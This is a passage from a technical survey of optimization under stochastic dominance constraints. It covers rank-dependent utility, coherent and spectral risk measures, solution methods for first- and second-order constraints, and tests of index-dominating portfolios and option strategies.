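for every share x. This is the optimal mean found earlier with a utility function that bends at 1. The extra weight is 1 on the worst half of the ranks and 0 on the best half, so a unit in the bad case again counts twice as much as a unit in the good case.

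Economists had already studied such weights as a theory of preference. John Quiggin (1982) proposed evaluating a lottery with outcomes z₁ ≤ … ≤ zₙ by

Σ u(zᵢ) [w(Pᵢ) − w(Pᵢ₋₁)],

where Pᵢ is the probability of the i worst outcomes together and P₀ = 0. The function u values money, and w determines how much each rank counts. Menahem Yaari's dual theory (1987) is the case u(z) = z, where all of the attitude to risk is in w. The multiplier of the quantile constraint has Yaari's form.

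Dentcheva and Ruszczyński (2012) showed that expected utility theory and the dual theory rest on parallel axioms about mixing. Each has an independence axiom, which says that if A is better than B, then mixing both with the same C in the same proportions preserves the ranking. Expected utility theory mixes probabilities, so an even mixture of the benchmark, which pays 0.6 or 1.5, and the portfolio, which pays 0.9 or 1.2, is a lottery with all four outcomes equally likely. The dual theory mixes quantiles, so it averages the two bad outcomes and the two good ones, and the mixture pays 0.75 or 1.35. Preferences that are linear under probability mixing lead to a utility of money, while those that are linear under quantile mixing lead to weights on ranks.

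These two readings can rank other choices differently. Consider a sure payment of 2 and a gamble that pays 1.2 or 3 with equal probability. The utility function that bends at 1 is linear above 1, so it ranks the gamble higher for its mean of 2.1. Under the rank-dependent reading, with a weight of 2 on the worst half and 1 on the best half, the gamble is worth (2 × 1.2 + 3)/3 = 1.8, less than the sure payment. Both readings support the same portfolio, and the constraint does not determine which one describes the investor.

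Weighting ranks also does not give the investor a fixed attitude to risk. When the risky asset's good payoff rises from 3 to 11, the weight on the worst half has to rise from 2 to 10, as does the slope of the implied utility function.

### Coherent and spectral risk measures

The multiplier in the running example also has a reading in terms of risk measures. Since G_X(1/2) is half of the CVaR at that level, maximizing Φ amounts to maximizing

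E[X] + ½ CVaR_{1/2}(X).

This is a mean-risk model in which the risk is −CVaR and has half the weight of the mean. As with the implied utility function, the benchmark and the available assets determine both the risk measure and its weight. *Duality between coherent risk measures and stochastic dominance constraints in risk-averse optimization* (2008) shows more generally that mean-risk models with law-invariant coherent risk measures appear as duals of dominance-constrained problems. A law-invariant measure depends only on the distribution of outcomes.

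A coherent risk measure satisfies four axioms. A position that is never worse than another has no greater risk. Adding a sure amount to a position lowers its risk by that amount. Multiplying a position by a positive number multiplies its risk by the same number. The risk of two positions held together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

Ruszczyński shows with two independent costs that value at risk, a quantile of the losses, violates the last axiom. Suppose each of two independent loans has a 4 percent chance of losing 1. At the 5 percent level, the value at risk of each loan is 0. But the chance that at least one fails is 7.84 percent, so the value at risk of the pair is 1. By contrast, the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases is 0.8 for each loan and about 1.03 for the pair, which is less than the 1.6 total for the two loans separately.

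A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels, with the sign reversed so that higher values mean more risk. Because each CVaR is an average over the worst ranks, the result is a weighted sum of sorted outcomes. Acerbi proved that such a sum is coherent if and only if the weights are nonnegative, never increase from worse to better outcomes, and add up to one. Value at risk fails this condition because it puts all its weight on a single rank. Some methods for training language models also use spectral weights.

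One example is the average of the lower of two independent draws from the same lottery. With four equally likely outcomes, the weights from worst to best are 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16. This score is a mixture of the four CVaRs in the table, with weights 1/8, 1/4, 3/8 and 1/4. It also equals the mean minus Gini's mean difference, a measure of spread that is half the average distance between two draws. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński proved that no available option dominates one that maximizes this score, provided the available outcomes form a convex, closed and bounded set. The score is twice the area under the absolute Lorenz curve, so it increases when part of the curve rises and no part falls. An option that maximizes CVaR at a single level can still be dominated, because another option can tie with it at that level and be better at every other.

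Second-order dominance bounds every spectral measure, because if X has at least as high a CVaR as Y at every level, it also has at least as high a weighted average of CVaRs, whatever the weights. Kusuoka's theorem extends this result to all law-invariant coherent measures, since each is the worst case over a set of such averages (*Quantifying the degree of risk aversion of spectral risk measures*, 2024). The theorem assumes a probability space that can be divided finely enough. Conversely, an option that is no riskier than Y on all of these measures dominates Y, because the negative of each CVaR is one of them.

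A bound on one spectral measure is much weaker than the dominance constraint. On the two-draw score, the option that pays 3, 4, 9 or 10 gets 4.875 and the benchmark that pays 2, 6, 7 or 9 gets 4.625, so the option passes even though its worst half has a lower mean. Changing the weights does not solve the problem. If the best outcome has no weight, lowering the benchmark's 9 to 7 leaves the score unchanged, although the mean falls and dominance fails. If the best outcome has any weight, a large enough prize can compensate for losses elsewhere. For example, an option that pays 0, 4, 9 or 30 gets 4.81 on the two-draw score and passes. The dominance constraint rejects this option however large the prize is, because its worst outcome is below the benchmark's worst outcome of 2.

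## Why first-order constraints are harder to compute than second-order ones

First-order constraints require more computation mostly because they lack the convexity that second-order constraints have when payoffs are linear or concave in the decision. An example with two assets is enough to show this difference.

### Two assets and their mix

Suppose two states are equally likely. Asset A pays 0 in the first state and 2 in the second, and asset B pays 2 in the first and 0 in the second. The benchmark pays 0 or 2 with equal probability. Each asset has the same distribution as the benchmark, so each dominates it in the first order. A half-and-half mix of the two assets always pays 1. The mix therefore pays 1 or less with probability 1, while the benchmark does so with probability 1/2, so the mix does not dominate the benchmark in the first order.

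A portfolio with a share x in A and the rest in B pays 2 − 2x in the first state and 2x in the second. Its better outcome reaches 2 only at x = 0 and x = 1, so only these two shares satisfy the first-order constraint. Every share from 0 to 1 satisfies the second-order constraint, because the mean is always 1 and the worst outcome is never below 0.

A method that improves a decision in small steps cannot cross such a gap. A search that starts at B stays there even if A has a lower fee, because every small move toward A violates the constraint. The number of separate pieces can also grow quickly. Twenty such pairs of assets, each with its own constraint, leave 2²⁰ permitted combinations, or about a million.

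The problem also arises with continuous distributions. Suppose the two assets have independent normal payoffs with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the benchmark has the same distribution. An equal mix of the two assets has a standard deviation of 0.71, so it pays 2 or less with probability 0.92, compared with 0.84 for the benchmark. Diversification makes both very good and very bad outcomes rarer, so someone who needs a very good outcome would prefer the benchmark.

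A first-order constraint can still permit a convex set of decisions in some cases. According to *Stability and Sensitivity of Optimization Problems with First Order Stochastic Dominance Constraints*, by Dentcheva, Henrion and Ruszczyński, the set is convex if the density of the random factors meets a generalized concavity condition and the payoff is quasi-concave in the decision and the random factors together. A payoff is quasi-concave if its value between two points is never below the lower of its values at those points. Portfolio payoffs generally fail this condition because they multiply shares by returns. Suppose one point is holding only asset A when A pays 1 and B pays 0, and the other is holding only B when B pays 1 and A pays 0. The payoff is 1 at both points. Midway between them, half is held in each asset and each pays 1/2, so the payoff is 1/2, below the 1 at either point.

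The multiplier also changes from a concave utility function to one that may not be concave. Dentcheva and colleagues state that, under a regularity condition, a local optimum of the first-order problem has an implied utility function that is nondecreasing but need not be concave. For example, it could be 0 below 2 and 1 at 2 and above. In the two-asset example, the expected value of this function is 1/2 for either asset alone and 0 for every mix, so the Lagrangian can have several peaks. A decision that meets the optimality conditions may then be better than nearby decisions but worse than a distant one.

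### Binary variables for first-order constraints

First-order dominance amounts to a continuum of probability constraints:

P(X ≥ η) ≥ P(Y ≥ η) for every η.

Dentcheva and Ruszczyński (2004), in *Semi-Infinite Probabilistic Optimization*, derived optimality conditions for this form with η restricted to an interval. As in the second-order theory, the restriction makes it possible for a decision to have a fixed amount of slack at every threshold considered. No decision can have this over all thresholds, because both probabilities approach 1 at very low thresholds and 0 at very high ones.

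If the benchmark Y takes the values y₁ < … < y_K, K constraints are enough: P(X < y_k) ≤ P(Y < y_k) for each k. The benchmark's distribution function is flat between neighboring values, so any violation there also appears just below the higher value.

To compute P(X < y_k), the optimizer has to count the scenarios in which the payoff is below y_k, and counting requires yes-or-no variables. Dai and colleagues reproduce a program that Noyan, Rudolf and Ruszczyński published in 2006. Let Xᵢ be the payoff in scenario i, pᵢ the scenario's probability, and q_j the probability of the benchmark outcome y_j. The program requires

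- Xᵢ + Cβᵢₖ ≥ y_k for every scenario i and benchmark outcome y_k,
- Σᵢ pᵢβᵢₖ ≤ q₁ + … + q_{k−1} for every k,
- βᵢₖ equal to 0 or 1.

Setting βᵢₖ = 1 allows the outcome in scenario i to fall below y_k, because the constant C is large enough that the first inequality then holds automatically. The second inequality limits the total probability of these scenarios. With M scenarios there are MK binary variables.

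Solvers usually solve a program like this by branch and bound. They first let the binary variables take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a linear program whose optimum is an upper bound on the original program's optimum. They then fix one variable at 0 in one subproblem and at 1 in another, solve the linear program for each, and repeat. They can discard a subproblem when its bound is no better than a solution they already have, so looser bounds leave more subproblems to solve.

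A large C can make the bounds very loose. Suppose a decision in the two-asset example pays 0 in both states. At the threshold 2, a binary β would have to be 1 in both states, so its expected value would exceed the limit of 1/2. With C = 100, a fractional β of 0.02 is enough, and the decision satisfies the relaxed constraints. With C = 2, the smallest constant that works here, the relaxed constraint becomes E[(2 − X)₊] ≤ 1, which is the second-order condition at that threshold.

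Noyan and co-authors also used the second-order constraint as a relaxation of the first-order one. Any decision that satisfies the first-order constraint also satisfies the second-order constraint, so the optimum of the relaxed problem is a valid upper bound on the optimum of the original. Later work added inequalities that cut off fractional solutions, along with heuristics that fix some variables in advance.

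### Shortfall variables for second-order constraints

The standard linear program for second-order dominance has almost the same layout, but each yes-or-no variable becomes a continuous variable sᵢₖ for the amount by which scenario i misses y_k:

- sᵢₖ ≥ 0 and sᵢₖ ≥ y_k − Xᵢ,
- Σᵢ pᵢsᵢₖ ≤ E[(y_k − Y)₊] for every k.

An sᵢₖ larger than the true shortfall only makes the last inequality harder to satisfy, so the program doesn't need to force the two to be equal. It has MK added variables and MK + K constraints, not counting the nonnegativity constraints. With 22 scenarios and 22 benchmark outcomes, that is 484 variables and 506 constraints. With a thousand of each, it is about a million variables and a million constraints. Sun and colleagues point out that linear programming solvers can handle millions of variables, but that the added variables are much harder to handle when the payoffs are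 nonlinear.

### Matching scenarios to benchmark outcomes

James Luedtke's *New Formulations for Optimization Under Stochastic Dominance Constraints* (2008) gives a more compact program for each order. Beare, Seo and Zheng (2024), in *Stochastic arbitrage with market index options*, apply both. Each scenario i distributes weights ψᵢₖ ≥ 0 over the benchmark outcomes so that

- Σₖ ψᵢₖ = 1,
- Σₖ ψᵢₖy_k ≤ Xᵢ,
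- the total probability matched to outcomes below y_k is at most P(Y < y_k), for every k.

If every weight must be 0 or 1, each scenario is matched with a single benchmark outcome no larger than its payoff, and the three conditions together are equivalent to first-order dominance. Allowing fractional weights makes the conditions equivalent to second-order dominance instead. Because the formulation has no large constant C, relaxing the binary variables always gives the second-order constraint rather than a looser one.

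The sure payoff of 1 in the two-asset example illustrates the difference. With binary weights, both states must match the benchmark outcome 0, because 2 exceeds the payoff. That gives 0 a probability of 1, twice what the benchmark allows. With fractional weights, each state can put half its weight on 0 and half on 2. The average is then 1 and the total probability on 0 is 1/2, so the match is allowed. Under fractional matching, a sure payoff counts as at least as good as a lottery with the same mean, as it does for risk-averse and risk-neutral people.

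The table compares the programs when the decision and the benchmark each have n outcomes. It leaves out the decision's own variables and constraints.

| Formulation | Order | Added variables | Constraints | Variables and constraints for n = 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noyan and co-authors | first | n² binary | n² + n | 19,600 and 19,740 |
| Shortfall variables | second | n² | n² + n | 19,600 and 19,740 |
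| Luedtke | first | n² binary, n continuous | 4n | 19,740 and 560 |
| Luedtke | second | n² + n | 4n | 19,740 and 560 |

Luedtke's two programs are the same size but take very different amounts of time to solve. Beare and colleagues consider an investor who holds the S&P 500 index and trades options on it to collect the largest premium for which the combined payoff still dominates the index alone. For dates in 2021, the second-order program took 0.20 seconds on average. An earlier linear program by Post and Longarela, with about n² constraints, took 3.82 seconds to reach the same solution.

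For the first-order version, the commercial solver Gurobi ran for ten hours on a single date with 140 index levels and 255 option contracts. The best portfolio it found earned a premium of 1.61 percent of the investment. Gurobi came close to that figure after three minutes, but runs much shorter than two minutes gave substantially lower premiums.

A better starting point saves most of this time. A heuristic based on an algorithm of Luedtke's solves the second-order program, sorts its payoffs and matches them in order with benchmark outcomes. It then solves the small linear program that remains when the matching is held fixed, and repeats until the premium stops rising. This took less than a second per date. Over 215 dates the average premium was 0.322 percent, compared with 0.335 percent when Gurobi ran for five minutes from its default start. The heuristic therefore found good first-order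 solutions quickly in this application, though it cannot prove that they are optimal.

### Cutting planes

The solver of Zverovich and colleagues, described above, adds inequalities for CVaR levels only when a solution violates them. The same approach works with thresholds and makes the second-order program much smaller. The expected shortfall at a threshold η equals the largest value of

Σ_{i∈J} pᵢ(η − Xᵢ)

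over all sets J of scenarios, because the best set contains exactly the scenarios that miss η. Each set therefore gives one linear inequality, which caps this sum at the benchmark's expected shortfall. A cutting-plane method adds these inequalities as needed:

1. Solve the problem without the dominance constraint.
2. Compare the solution's expected shortfall with the benchmark's at every benchmark outcome, and find the threshold with the largest violation.
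3. If there is no violation, stop.
4. Otherwise, add the inequality for the scenarios that miss this threshold, and solve again.

In the running example of a safe and a risky asset, the first solution puts everything in the risky asset and pays 0 or 3. It falls short of 0.6 by 0.3 on average, whereas the benchmark never falls short of it. Only the bad case contributes to the shortfall, so the new inequality is ½(0.6 − (1 − x)) ≤ 0, or x ≤ 0.4. The violation at 1.5 is equally large and leads to the same inequality. The next solution, x = 0.4, passes at both thresholds, so this one inequality replaces four shortfall variables and six constraints.

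Sun and colleagues trace the approach to Rudolf and Ruszczyński and to Fábián, Mitra and Roman. Rudolf and Ruszczyński's method can add an inequality for every threshold in each round. Fábián and co-authors' method uses the largest violation, as in the steps above, and applies to linear models. Sun and colleagues extended it to nonlinear payoffs. They also tested a method that moves the largest violation into the objective as a penalty, and found that both of their methods were faster than Fábián and co-authors' method.

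A cutting-plane method can need few iterations even in large problems. Dentcheva and Yi used one to plan emergency supplies for three target areas under 2,700 scenarios of demand and road damage, and it needed three iterations. But every solution before the last one violates the constraint, so stopping early gives a decision with too high an objective value and no guarantee of dominance.

Linear cuts cannot do the same for first-order constraints. In the two-asset example, a cut would have to exclude the half-and-half mix and keep both assets, but any linear inequality that holds for both assets also holds for that mix.

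### Fewer test points

Lakshmanan and colleagues reduce the number of constraints by finding the thresholds where a violation could be largest. For second-order dominance, the gap S_X(η) − S_Y(η) has slope F_X(η) − F_Y(η), so it can peak only where the two distribution functions cross. It is therefore enough to check that the gap is not positive at those crossings.

The same argument is more useful for higher orders. Third-order dominance compares E[(η − X)₊²] with E[(η − Y)₊²]. These curves bend between the benchmark's outcomes, so checking only those outcomes can miss a violation. The gap between the curves can peak only where the expected shortfalls are equal, so those are the points to check.

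The new method used 3 constraints on a problem from Dentcheva and Ruszczyński's 2003 paper, which has 22 years of returns on eight assets and an equally weighted portfolio as the benchmark. The 2003 formulation needs 506 constraints, and one by Kuosmanen needs 550. All three gave the same portfolio, with a mean return of 11.00 percent. For third-order dominance, the new method again used 3 constraints and reached 11.03 percent, while a method by Post and Kopa used 508 and reached 11.02 percent.

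The drop from 506 constraints to 3 overstates the reduction in computation. The 506 are linear with fixed thresholds, while the 3 are nonlinear and have thresholds that move whenever the portfolio changes, so the algorithm has to solve for those thresholds too. It also has to check for violations elsewhere in the benchmark's range. Lakshmanan and colleagues compare numbers of constraints, not solution times, and a modern solver can easily handle 506 linear constraints. They give no general formula for how many constraints a problem will need. The reduction also applies only from the second order upward, so it does not help with first-order constraints.

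A first-order constraint may allow little improvement over the benchmark. For the same data, Dai and colleagues report that the best portfolio under this constraint has a mean return of 10.65 percent. This matches the benchmark's mean, since the eight assets' mean returns also average 10.65 percent. If one outcome dominates another in the first order and both have the same mean, they must have the same distribution. To two decimals, the first-order constraint left no room for improvement, while the second-order constraint allowed a gain of 0.35 percentage points.

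Higher orders loosen the constraint further. In another test by Lakshmanan and colleagues, which used 22 daily returns on five sector portfolios, the highest achievable mean daily return rose from about 0.30 percent at the second order to about 0.35 percent at infinite order, which compares only the worst outcomes. At infinite order, almost all of the money was in one sector.

### Gradient steps and penalties

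All of these programs use a fixed list of scenarios, whereas Dai and colleagues' light-SD solver draws new scenarios at every step. It samples N outcomes of the current decision and N of the benchmark, then finds the thresholds η at which the decision's sampled shortfall is too large compared with the benchmark's. It averages the functions −(η − t)₊ over those thresholds to form a temporary utility function. It then changes the decision slightly in the direction that most increases the objective plus the expected value of this utility.

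Each step of Light-SD needs memory proportional to the number of scenarios, N, and nearly proportional computing time. A linear program needs memory proportional to N² and time that can grow with N³, so doubling the scenarios can multiply the time by eight. In one hour, the older formulations could use at most 512 samples. Light-SD converged in about 10,000 steps with 512 new samples each, or about five million in total. After an hour on a GPU, its plan for a 100-node supply network violated the second-order constraint at 0.05 percent of thresholds. An hour on CPUs gave a plan that cost 16 percent more.

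In exchange, light-SD satisfies the constraint only approximately. It limits the total weight λ of the temporary utility function, because it could not learn reliably from samples without a limit. To rule out violations larger than ε, λ must be at least 2C/ε, where C here bounds the size of the objective. The convergence proof covers second-order constraints with concave objectives and payoffs, and even there some sampling error remains.

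For first-order constraints, the temporary utility is made of step functions. These have no slope for a gradient method to follow, so Dai and colleagues replace them with smooth curves. On the eight-asset data, the resulting portfolio had a mean within 0.19 percent of the first-order optimum but violated the constraint at 5.4 percent of thresholds, compared with 26.3 percent for the second-order solution. These violation rates do not measure the size of the violations, so a large violation at a few thresholds would barely raise them.

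The transport-distance penalty of Dentcheva and Yi turns out to be closely related. They prove that, for second-order dominance, the distance from X to the nearest distribution that dominates the benchmark is

max(0, max over η of [S_X(η) − S_Y(η)]).

Raising outcomes by an average of δ lowers the expected shortfall at any threshold by at most δ, so the distance cannot be smaller than the largest violation. The proof then constructs a dominating distribution exactly that far away, which shows that the distance equals the largest violation. When light-SD puts all its weight on the worst threshold, it subtracts λ times the largest violation, provided that threshold is in the range it checks.

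The formula removes the need to solve a separate transport problem, and Dentcheva and Yi combine it with cutting planes. The table gives their results for the emergency supply problem, where lower costs are better and the benchmark's expected cost is 3,062.56.

| Penalty weight | Expected cost | Distance from dominance | Iterations | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,837.33 | 20.00 | 2 | 12.9 |
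| 5 | 2,867.64 | 6.58 | 10 | 63.9 |
| 15 | 2,894.44 | 1.70 | 10 | 64.0 |
| 50 | 2,948.00 | 0 | 5 | 31.7 |

Another test used a benchmark that no plan could dominate. A weight of 5 reduced the distance from 79.69 to 45.21 and raised the expected cost to 2,923.03. With an ordinary constraint, no plan would have been feasible.

Dentcheva and Yi state that, if some decision dominates the benchmark, any weight at least as large as the objective's Lipschitz constant (its steepest slope) gives the constrained solution. The running example contradicts this, because the mean rises by only 0.5 per unit of x but the weight has to exceed 1, as shown earlier. They also suggest raising the weight until the distance reaches zero, which is safer but would never end in the earlier example with squared losses.

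A penalty on average distance is also small for rare disasters. The earlier gamble with a one-in-a-thousand chance of −99.2 is 0.0998 away from dominating the running benchmark, and a portfolio with x = 0.6, which pays 0.4 or 2.2, is 0.1 away. The two therefore receive almost the same penalty, whereas the full constraint rules out both.

For first-order dominance, the distance is easy to compute but hard to minimize. The nearest dominating distribution takes the higher of the portfolio's and the benchmark's quantiles at every rank. In the two-asset example, the distance for a portfolio with share x is therefore x or 1 − x, whichever is smaller. It is zero at either asset and rises to 0.5 at the equal mix. If the distance has a large enough weight in the objective, a local search that starts at B gets stuck there, because moving toward the cheaper asset A first makes the objective worse. Finding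 A then requires several starting points or binary variables.

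## Portfolios that must dominate a market index

Most tests of dominance constraints have used stock portfolios, where a benchmark is easy to find. The investor chooses what share of the money to put in each asset, usually without short selling, and the benchmark is the return of a market index. The basic model maximizes the portfolio's expected return subject to second-order dominance over the index. Researchers usually estimate both return distributions from past data, treating each day or week as equally likely.

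Dentcheva and Ruszczyński developed this model in *Portfolio optimization with stochastic dominance constraints* (2006). Their data were 616 weekly returns on 719 assets, from spring 1990 to spring 2002. Their four benchmarks were equally weighted indexes of the 26, 54, 82 and 200 assets with the highest average returns over those years. The standard linear program would have needed 379,456 shortfall variables, so they solved the dual problem, which searches over utility functions.

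For the index of 26 fast-growing assets, the implied utility function was almost a straight line, with a penalty only on very negative returns. For the more diversified index of 200 assets, the function was steeper and curved even at positive returns. Dominating a safer benchmark thus required more risk aversion. But Dentcheva and Ruszczyński chose the benchmarks with hindsight and used no later data, so we cannot tell from the study how such portfolios would have performed.

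### Maximizing the margin over the index

Enhanced indexing means trying to do somewhat better than an index. Roman, Mitra and Zverovich (2013) used a model that maximizes the portfolio's margin over the index instead of the portfolio's expected return. Given T past returns, for every s from 1 to T, the model subtracts the sum of the index's s worst returns from the sum of the portfolio's s worst returns and divides the difference by T. It maximizes the smallest of these gaps.

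A scaled version divides by s instead of T, so it compares the averages of the s worst returns. The smallest gap is then the constant ϑ that Zverovich and colleagues use to measure dominance. The portfolio dominates the index in the sample if ϑ is zero or more.

In the running example, a portfolio with a share x in the risky asset beats the benchmark by 0.4 − x in the worst half of outcomes and by x/2 − 0.05 on average. The smaller of these two margins is largest at x = 0.3, where both are 0.1. This portfolio pays 0.7 or 1.6, which is 0.1 more than the benchmark in each case. Maximizing the mean under the constraint gave x = 0.4 instead, which leaves no margin in the bad case.

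The unscaled version halves the first gap and chooses x = 0.25. With 200 daily returns, it divides the gap on the worst day by 200, so the worst few days largely determine the portfolio. Valle and Beasley (2025), in *Enhanced indexation using both equity assets and index options*, prefer the scaled version because it gives more weight to good returns.

### Performance in later data

A portfolio that dominates the index in the historical sample may not dominate it afterwards, because the optimizer gives more weight to stocks that happened to do well in the sample. Roman, Mitra and Zverovich nevertheless reported that their portfolios beat the FTSE 100, the S&P 500 and the Nikkei 225, held few stocks even with no explicit limit on the number, and needed little rebalancing.

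Valle and Beasley's test on the S&P 500 covers January 2018 to August 2025. Every 21 trading days, they used the previous 200 daily returns to choose a new portfolio, limited to stocks in the index at the time. They also tried adding 12 rules for trading index options, such as buying puts after the index has fallen. The table compares the results with the index and with SPY, an exchange-traded fund that tracks it.

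| Portfolio | Final value of $1 | Annual growth | Average return on worst 5% of days | Largest fall from a peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks and options | $3.61 | 18.5% | −3.21% | 21.4% |
| Stocks only | $2.89 | 15.1% | −3.30% | 30.0% |
| SPY | $2.61 | 13.5% | −3.02% | 33.7% |
| S&P 500 | $2.31 | 11.7% | −3.04% | 33.9% |

The stock portfolio grew faster than the index, but its worst 5 percent of days were worse than the index's, so it did not dominate the index in the later data. The same is true of the portfolio with stocks and options.

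The stock portfolio's advantage came from falling markets. In periods that Valle and Beasley classified as bear markets, it lost 30 percent a year while the index lost 45 percent. In bull markets, it gained 29 percent a year and the index gained 31 percent. They classified the periods afterwards from the price chart, so an investor could not have known in advance which kind was coming.

These returns leave out trading costs, although the stock portfolio traded about 49 percent of its value at each rebalancing. Valle and Beasley calculate that a cost of 0.51 percent of the amount traded would have reduced its final value to that of the S&P 500. They compare this with typical costs of 0.15 to 0.30 percent for institutions. But an investor who wants the index can buy SPY, and when the portfolio is compared with SPY, the same formula gives a break-even cost of about 0.23 percent. Typical trading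 costs could therefore have eliminated the portfolio's advantage over SPY.

The break-even cost for stocks and options is higher, at 1 percent against the S&P 500, but the option returns are less reliable. Valle and Beasley had no historical option prices, so they calculated prices with the Black–Scholes formula and assumed that investors could buy and sell at exactly those prices.

Diversification rules may improve out-of-sample results. *Subset second-order stochastic dominance for enhanced indexation* (Valle, Beasley and Meade, 2024) looks for a portfolio within each market sector that dominates that sector's index, and lets the optimizer decide how much to invest in each sector. It found that these sector constraints did so for the S&P 500. *Enhanced optimal tracking error portfolio via quantile regression with SSD constraints* (Bonomelli, Cassader and colleagues, 2026) keeps the portfolio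 close to the index and also requires dominance. It reports significant improvements when the list of stocks is narrowed beforehand.

Results also vary by market. *Is the Index Efficient?* (2022) examines 17 stock indexes and finds that most were inefficient in the long run, meaning that some combination of an index's own industries dominated it in the second order. Past dominance also helped predict future dominance over short periods. Trading on this made risk-averse investors better off, especially in European and developing markets, but the gains were not consistent for the S&P 100 or the Nikkei 225.

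Investors may not need dominance to get these gains. In *Improved Portfolio Choice Using Second-Order Stochastic Dominance*, Hodder, Jackwerth and Kolokolova (2014) found that dominance-based portfolios did better than equally weighted portfolios and portfolios with the best ratio of return to risk. But a portfolio that minimized variance while matching the benchmark's mean return did just as well.

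### Third-order dominance and industry momentum

Post and Kopa (2016), in *Portfolio Choice based on Third-degree Stochastic Dominance*, make a similar comparison over a much longer period. They argue that second-order dominance is too strict because it rules out a portfolio if any risk-averse investor would prefer the benchmark, even one who dislikes positive skewness (a small chance of an unusually good outcome). Third-order dominance leaves out investors who dislike positive skewness.

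In Post and Kopa's example, the benchmark pays 0.90, 1.10 or 1.30 with equal probability, and the alternative pays 0.97, 1.00 or at least 1.34. The alternative fails the second-order test because its two worst outcomes add up to 1.97, less than the benchmark's 2.00. Yet it has a better worst case and a higher mean, and they expect every plausible investor to choose it. It does satisfy the third-order condition.

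Their benchmark was an index of all common stocks on the main US exchanges, and the portfolios combined 49 industries. At the start of each quarter from 1928 to 2014, they used the previous year's daily returns to find the portfolio with the highest mean return under a given risk constraint. They also included a simple rule that invests equally in the 15 industries with the best returns over the previous year. The table gives average annual returns in excess of Treasury yields.

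| Portfolio | In sample | Out of sample |
|---|---|---|
| Index | 8.16% | 8.16% |
| Best 15 industries | 29.17% | 12.66% |
| Variance no higher than the index's | 41.54% | 14.55% |
| Second-order dominance | 42.69% | 14.79% |
| Third-order dominance | 43.73% | 14.98% |

The third-order portfolio beat the index by 35.56 percentage points a year in the sample but by only 6.81 points afterwards, though the smaller gain was still large and statistically significant. The portfolio's largest fall from a peak was 36.6 percent, compared with 68.8 percent for the index.

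Most of this gain, 4.50 of the 6.81 points, came from the 15-industry rule, because industries that have recently done well tend to keep doing well for a few months. Replacing the variance constraint with second-order dominance added only 0.24 points, and moving to third order added another 0.19. The t-statistics of these two differences are 0.42 and 0.88, far below the value of about 2 that researchers usually require.

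The strategy also depends on momentum continuing. It lagged the index for a long period in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Post and Kopa report that longer estimation or holding periods made the results substantially worse. They don't deduct trading costs, which they suggest investors could keep down by using industry exchange-traded funds.

### Stochastic arbitrage with index options

Options provide a different test, because an investor can use them to reshape the distribution of the index. Suppose the index will be at 90, 100 or 110 with equal probability. A package of options that pays 10 in the lowest case and requires a payment of 10 in the highest turns this into a certain 100, which dominates the index in the second order. If the market also pays the investor to take on the package, Beare and colleagues call it a stochastic arbitrage. Unlike an ordinary arbitrage, which cannot lose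 money in any state, it can leave the investor worse off than the index alone, but every risk-averse investor who holds the index would still want it.

The argument depends on knowing the probabilities. If they are really 20, 30 and 50 percent, the mean of the index is 103, so the certain 100 no longer dominates it. The investor gives up 3 on average in exchange for whatever premium the package paid.

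Beare and colleagues encountered this problem in S&P 500 options from 2004 to 2021. They assumed purchases at the ask price and sales at the bid price, so the results account for the spread. With a symmetric model of monthly returns, they found many stochastic arbitrages, which then performed very poorly. The model overestimated the probability of moderate losses and underestimated that of moderate gains, so the optimal trades were to buy options that paid off after moderate losses and sell options that paid off after moderate gains. With a skewed model, they found very few stochastic arbitrages, and the chosen portfolios performed much like the index.

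Most of the apparent opportunities therefore came from errors in the return model. Valle and Beasley's option results also warrant caution, because the Black–Scholes formula assumes normally distributed log returns and they used a single volatility for all strike prices.

### Investors who seek risk over losses

The investors so far have been risk-averse or have maximized the mean, but experiments in behavioral economics suggest that many people are risk-averse about gains and risk-seeking about losses. Their utility function is S-shaped, concave above a reference point and convex below it. *Stochastic Dominance Constrained Optimization with S-shaped Utilities* studies how a dominance constraint affects their choices in a complete market, where an investor can buy or sell a payoff in any state of the world.

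Such an investor may want to take unlimited risk. Suppose a gain of g has utility √g and a loss of L has utility −2√L. A crash has a 1 percent chance of happening, and a promise to pay 1 in a crash sells for 0.05, five times its expected payout, because money is most valuable then. Promising to pay L in a crash raises 0.05L, which buys about 0.053L in every other state if interest is zero. Expected utility is then about 0.21√L, which grows without limit as L rises, so there is no best choice.

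The usual remedy is a liquidation boundary, a fixed level below which wealth may not fall. A first-order dominance constraint can replace this boundary because it sets a minimum at every quantile of wealth. If the benchmark loses 20 in its worst 1 percent of cases, the investor cannot take a position that loses more than 20 in a crash.

In the optimal solution, the investor's worst outcomes fall in the states where money is most expensive, so each state has a matching benchmark quantile q. The investor compares q with c, the wealth that would be optimal at that state's prices under the concave part of the utility function alone. If q is above the reference point, the investor takes the larger of q and c. If q is below it, the investor takes c only when c exceeds a cutoff C, and otherwise takes q. C is the wealth at which a straight line from the utility at q touches the concave part of the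 curve.

With the utilities above and q = −20, the cutoff is about 1.1, so in such a state the investor either gains at least 1.1 or loses the full 20. The constraint caps the investor's loss but does not make the investor cautious about smaller losses.

Second-order constraints are harder to handle here because the duality argument needs a concave objective. The paper proposes an approximate method:

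1. Find the best payoff within the budget, ignoring the dominance constraint.
2. Compare its quantiles with the benchmark's. The ranks at which it pays less form the "poor performance region".
3. If this region is empty, the payoff already dominates the benchmark and the method stops.
4. Otherwise, divide the region into parts and change the payoff there until the integrated quantiles satisfy the constraint. Elsewhere, keep to the unconstrained strategy.

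Roughly, the investor follows the benchmark in bad states and their own strategy in good ones. The method produces a payoff that satisfies the constraint, but not necessarily the best such payoff. Its first step requires solving the problem without the constraint, so an investor with an S-shaped utility still needs a lower limit on wealth. The paper uses the same regions to structure a neural network, which found better solutions faster than a standard network.

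### Choosing the benchmark

If the investor can buy every asset in an index, the index itself satisfies the constraint, so the problem always has a solution in the sample. The possible improvement depends on the index. Post and Kopa tried 21 benchmarks on data from 2013, ranging from the portfolio with the lowest variance to the one with the highest mean. The lowest-variance benchmark allowed the most improvement, while the highest-mean benchmark already had the highest possible mean. Under first-order dominance, they found no improvement on any of the 21.

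A more ambitious benchmark, such as the one in the running example that pays 0.6 or 2, may be impossible to dominate. In the complete-market model, a benchmark can be dominated exactly when the budget covers the cheapest payoff with the benchmark's distribution, because no payoff that dominates the benchmark costs less.

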